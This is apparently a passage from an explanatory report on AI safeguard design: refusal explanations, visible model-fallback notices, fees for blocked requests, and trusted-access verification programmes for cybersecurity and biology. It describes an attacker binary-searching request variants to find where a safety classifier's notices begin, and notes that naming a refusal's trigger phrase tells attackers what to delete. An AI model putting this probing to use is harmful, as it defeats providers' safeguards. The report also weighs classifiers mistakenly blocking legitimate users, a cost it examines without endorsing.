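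That effect is plausible but untested. The prompts were also all harmful, so models may be less judgemental when they refuse a legitimate request. The volunteers in the Zheng experiment did prefer refusals with a reason to refusals without one, particularly for transparency.

A practical reason would probably help the nurse more than a moral one. If the chatbot told her that it doesn't answer toxicology questions but a poison centre does, she would know not to waste time rewording her question. However, naming the exact phrase that caused the refusal would also show an attacker what to delete. Naming only the subject reveals much less, especially if the provider already publishes a list of restricted subjects, as Anthropic does.

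### Showing the fallback

When Claude switches to a weaker model, the user sees a notice and the name of the model that wrote the answer, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. Users get an answer at once, so they have less reason to give up or go elsewhere, and they can see that a less capable model wrote it. Researchers' anger at Fable 5's hidden safeguard suggests that professional users, at least, want to be told. But nobody appears to have published a comparison of how many users stay after a visible switch, a hidden one or a refusal.

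An attacker can also learn from the same notice that the classifier has flagged his request. If he can arrange 1,000 versions of a request from the most innocent to the most explicit, he can find where the notices begin in about ten attempts by trying the middle one and then halving the range each time. With a hidden fallback, he would have to guess from the quality of each answer whether the request had been flagged. A provider can respond by widening the safety margin, but it would then flag more harmless requests.

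Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests, which it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge won't deter someone making ten attempts, but it could deter someone running a program that makes millions. Honest users flagged by mistake also have to pay it.

### Checking who the user is

Some legitimate work is inherently dangerous. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier, it noted that scientists isolated toxic parts of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Even a perfect classifier would flag questions like theirs as dual-use, and trusted access is meant for people who need to ask them.

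Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming software flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, to test them |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
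| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Applicants need a paid plan, a developer API account or an account with a cloud company. Individuals show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their registration number and describe their security work. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs a recognised credential, such as an accreditation or credit for finding a recently published software flaw. Approved users can work with the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but Anthropic still prohibits some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, and warns users to expect some mistaken blocks.

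OpenAI runs a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. In April 2026, it limited its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa (2026), a newsletter for software security staff. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes enrolling in OpenAI's programme and then applying for Anthropic's.

Access programs for biology are narrower. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program covers organisations' internal research and development. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have a service agreement with the company. To grant trusted access for biology research, OpenAI asks applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and to show that the research fits their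 institution's mission.

Neither company appears to have published how many people have enrolled. Anthropic says only that high demand is delaying Red Team reviews. Without enrolment figures, outsiders can't estimate what share of blocked legitimate requests these programmes now let through. That share is roughly

share of blocked legitimate requests from eligible people × share of those people who enrol × share of their blocks that end

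If the three values were 40%, 30% and 80%, trusted access would unblock about 10% of the requests. Even a generous programme unblocks few requests if few eligible people apply.

### Who is left out

A penetration tester who works alone can get Defense Access, but it doesn't cover penetration testing. A small firm without a recognised credential can still qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. Universities can apply for Red Team Access too, but it covers only the team named in the application, not a student practising at home with a free account.

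People outside the United States can apply, since Anthropic accepts passports and national identity cards. However, it reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government, which might deter a foreign power company from applying.

The biology programmes are designed for research institutions, so they don't suit the nurse with a question about one patient very well. A less formal approach may help her more. Anthropic says it is working to factor "account trust signals" into what its classifiers block. If a long history of ordinary use counted in her favour, she wouldn't have to apply for anything. A new user with the same question would still be at a disadvantage.

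Verification can also replace the deterrent of refusals with that of data retention. Anthropic generally requires members of the cybersecurity programme to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. A consultant with confidential client files may prefer being refused to having her work stored on a provider's servers, or she may use a local model to avoid both.

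### Stolen and false credentials

An account with looser safeguards is worth more to a thief, and ReliaQuest has found a seller offering what he said were verified security accounts. Anthropic requires members to use multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password. Organisations must also replace their API keys, the codes that let software use Claude, at least every seven days. A key replaced weekly and stolen at a random time would work for another three and a half days on average. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys.

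The user limits reduce the damage if a whole team turns out to be dishonest. In Anthropic's developer console, an organisation that exceeds its limit loses access in every workspace until it removes the extra people. To make false claims harder, Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public registry, and it usually doesn't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot. None of these checks would stop an employee of a legitimate security firm who decides to attack someone.

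They do take up honest users' time. Defense Access covers the sort of work that Hugging Face's investigators were doing, but even a two-day review could have seriously delayed them.

The closest thing to evidence that trusted access keeps users from leaving is one anecdote. A security researcher whose account appears in AppSec Santa was blocked by Claude in the morning, applied to Anthropic's programme and was approved that afternoon. He didn't need to disguise his request or find another model. People who were rejected, or who downloaded an open-weight model instead of applying, are less likely to publish such accounts.

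### Results without access to the model

Providers can also let people benefit from a powerful model without letting them give it instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the risk comes from direct access, because an attacker can try to steer the model. Anthropic's Claude Security product uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested repair. The customer can't ask Mythos 5 to write an exploit for a flaw, and a person has to approve every repair. Anthropic is also helping other security companies build the model into their products on similar terms.

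This could reach people who are left out by verification, such as the IT staff of a small hospital who have no security certificates but already pay for a security product. They also wouldn't have refusals to get around by rewording their prompts, because they never prompt the restricted model themselves. Claude Security itself is open only to customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan, though Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for groups that secure open-source software.

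A fixed product can do only the jobs its designers planned for. For instance, a tool that scans code for flaws would not have decoded the attacker's messages for Hugging Face. Defenders doing that kind of work must be able to ask the model new questions, but that flexibility also makes the model useful to attackers.
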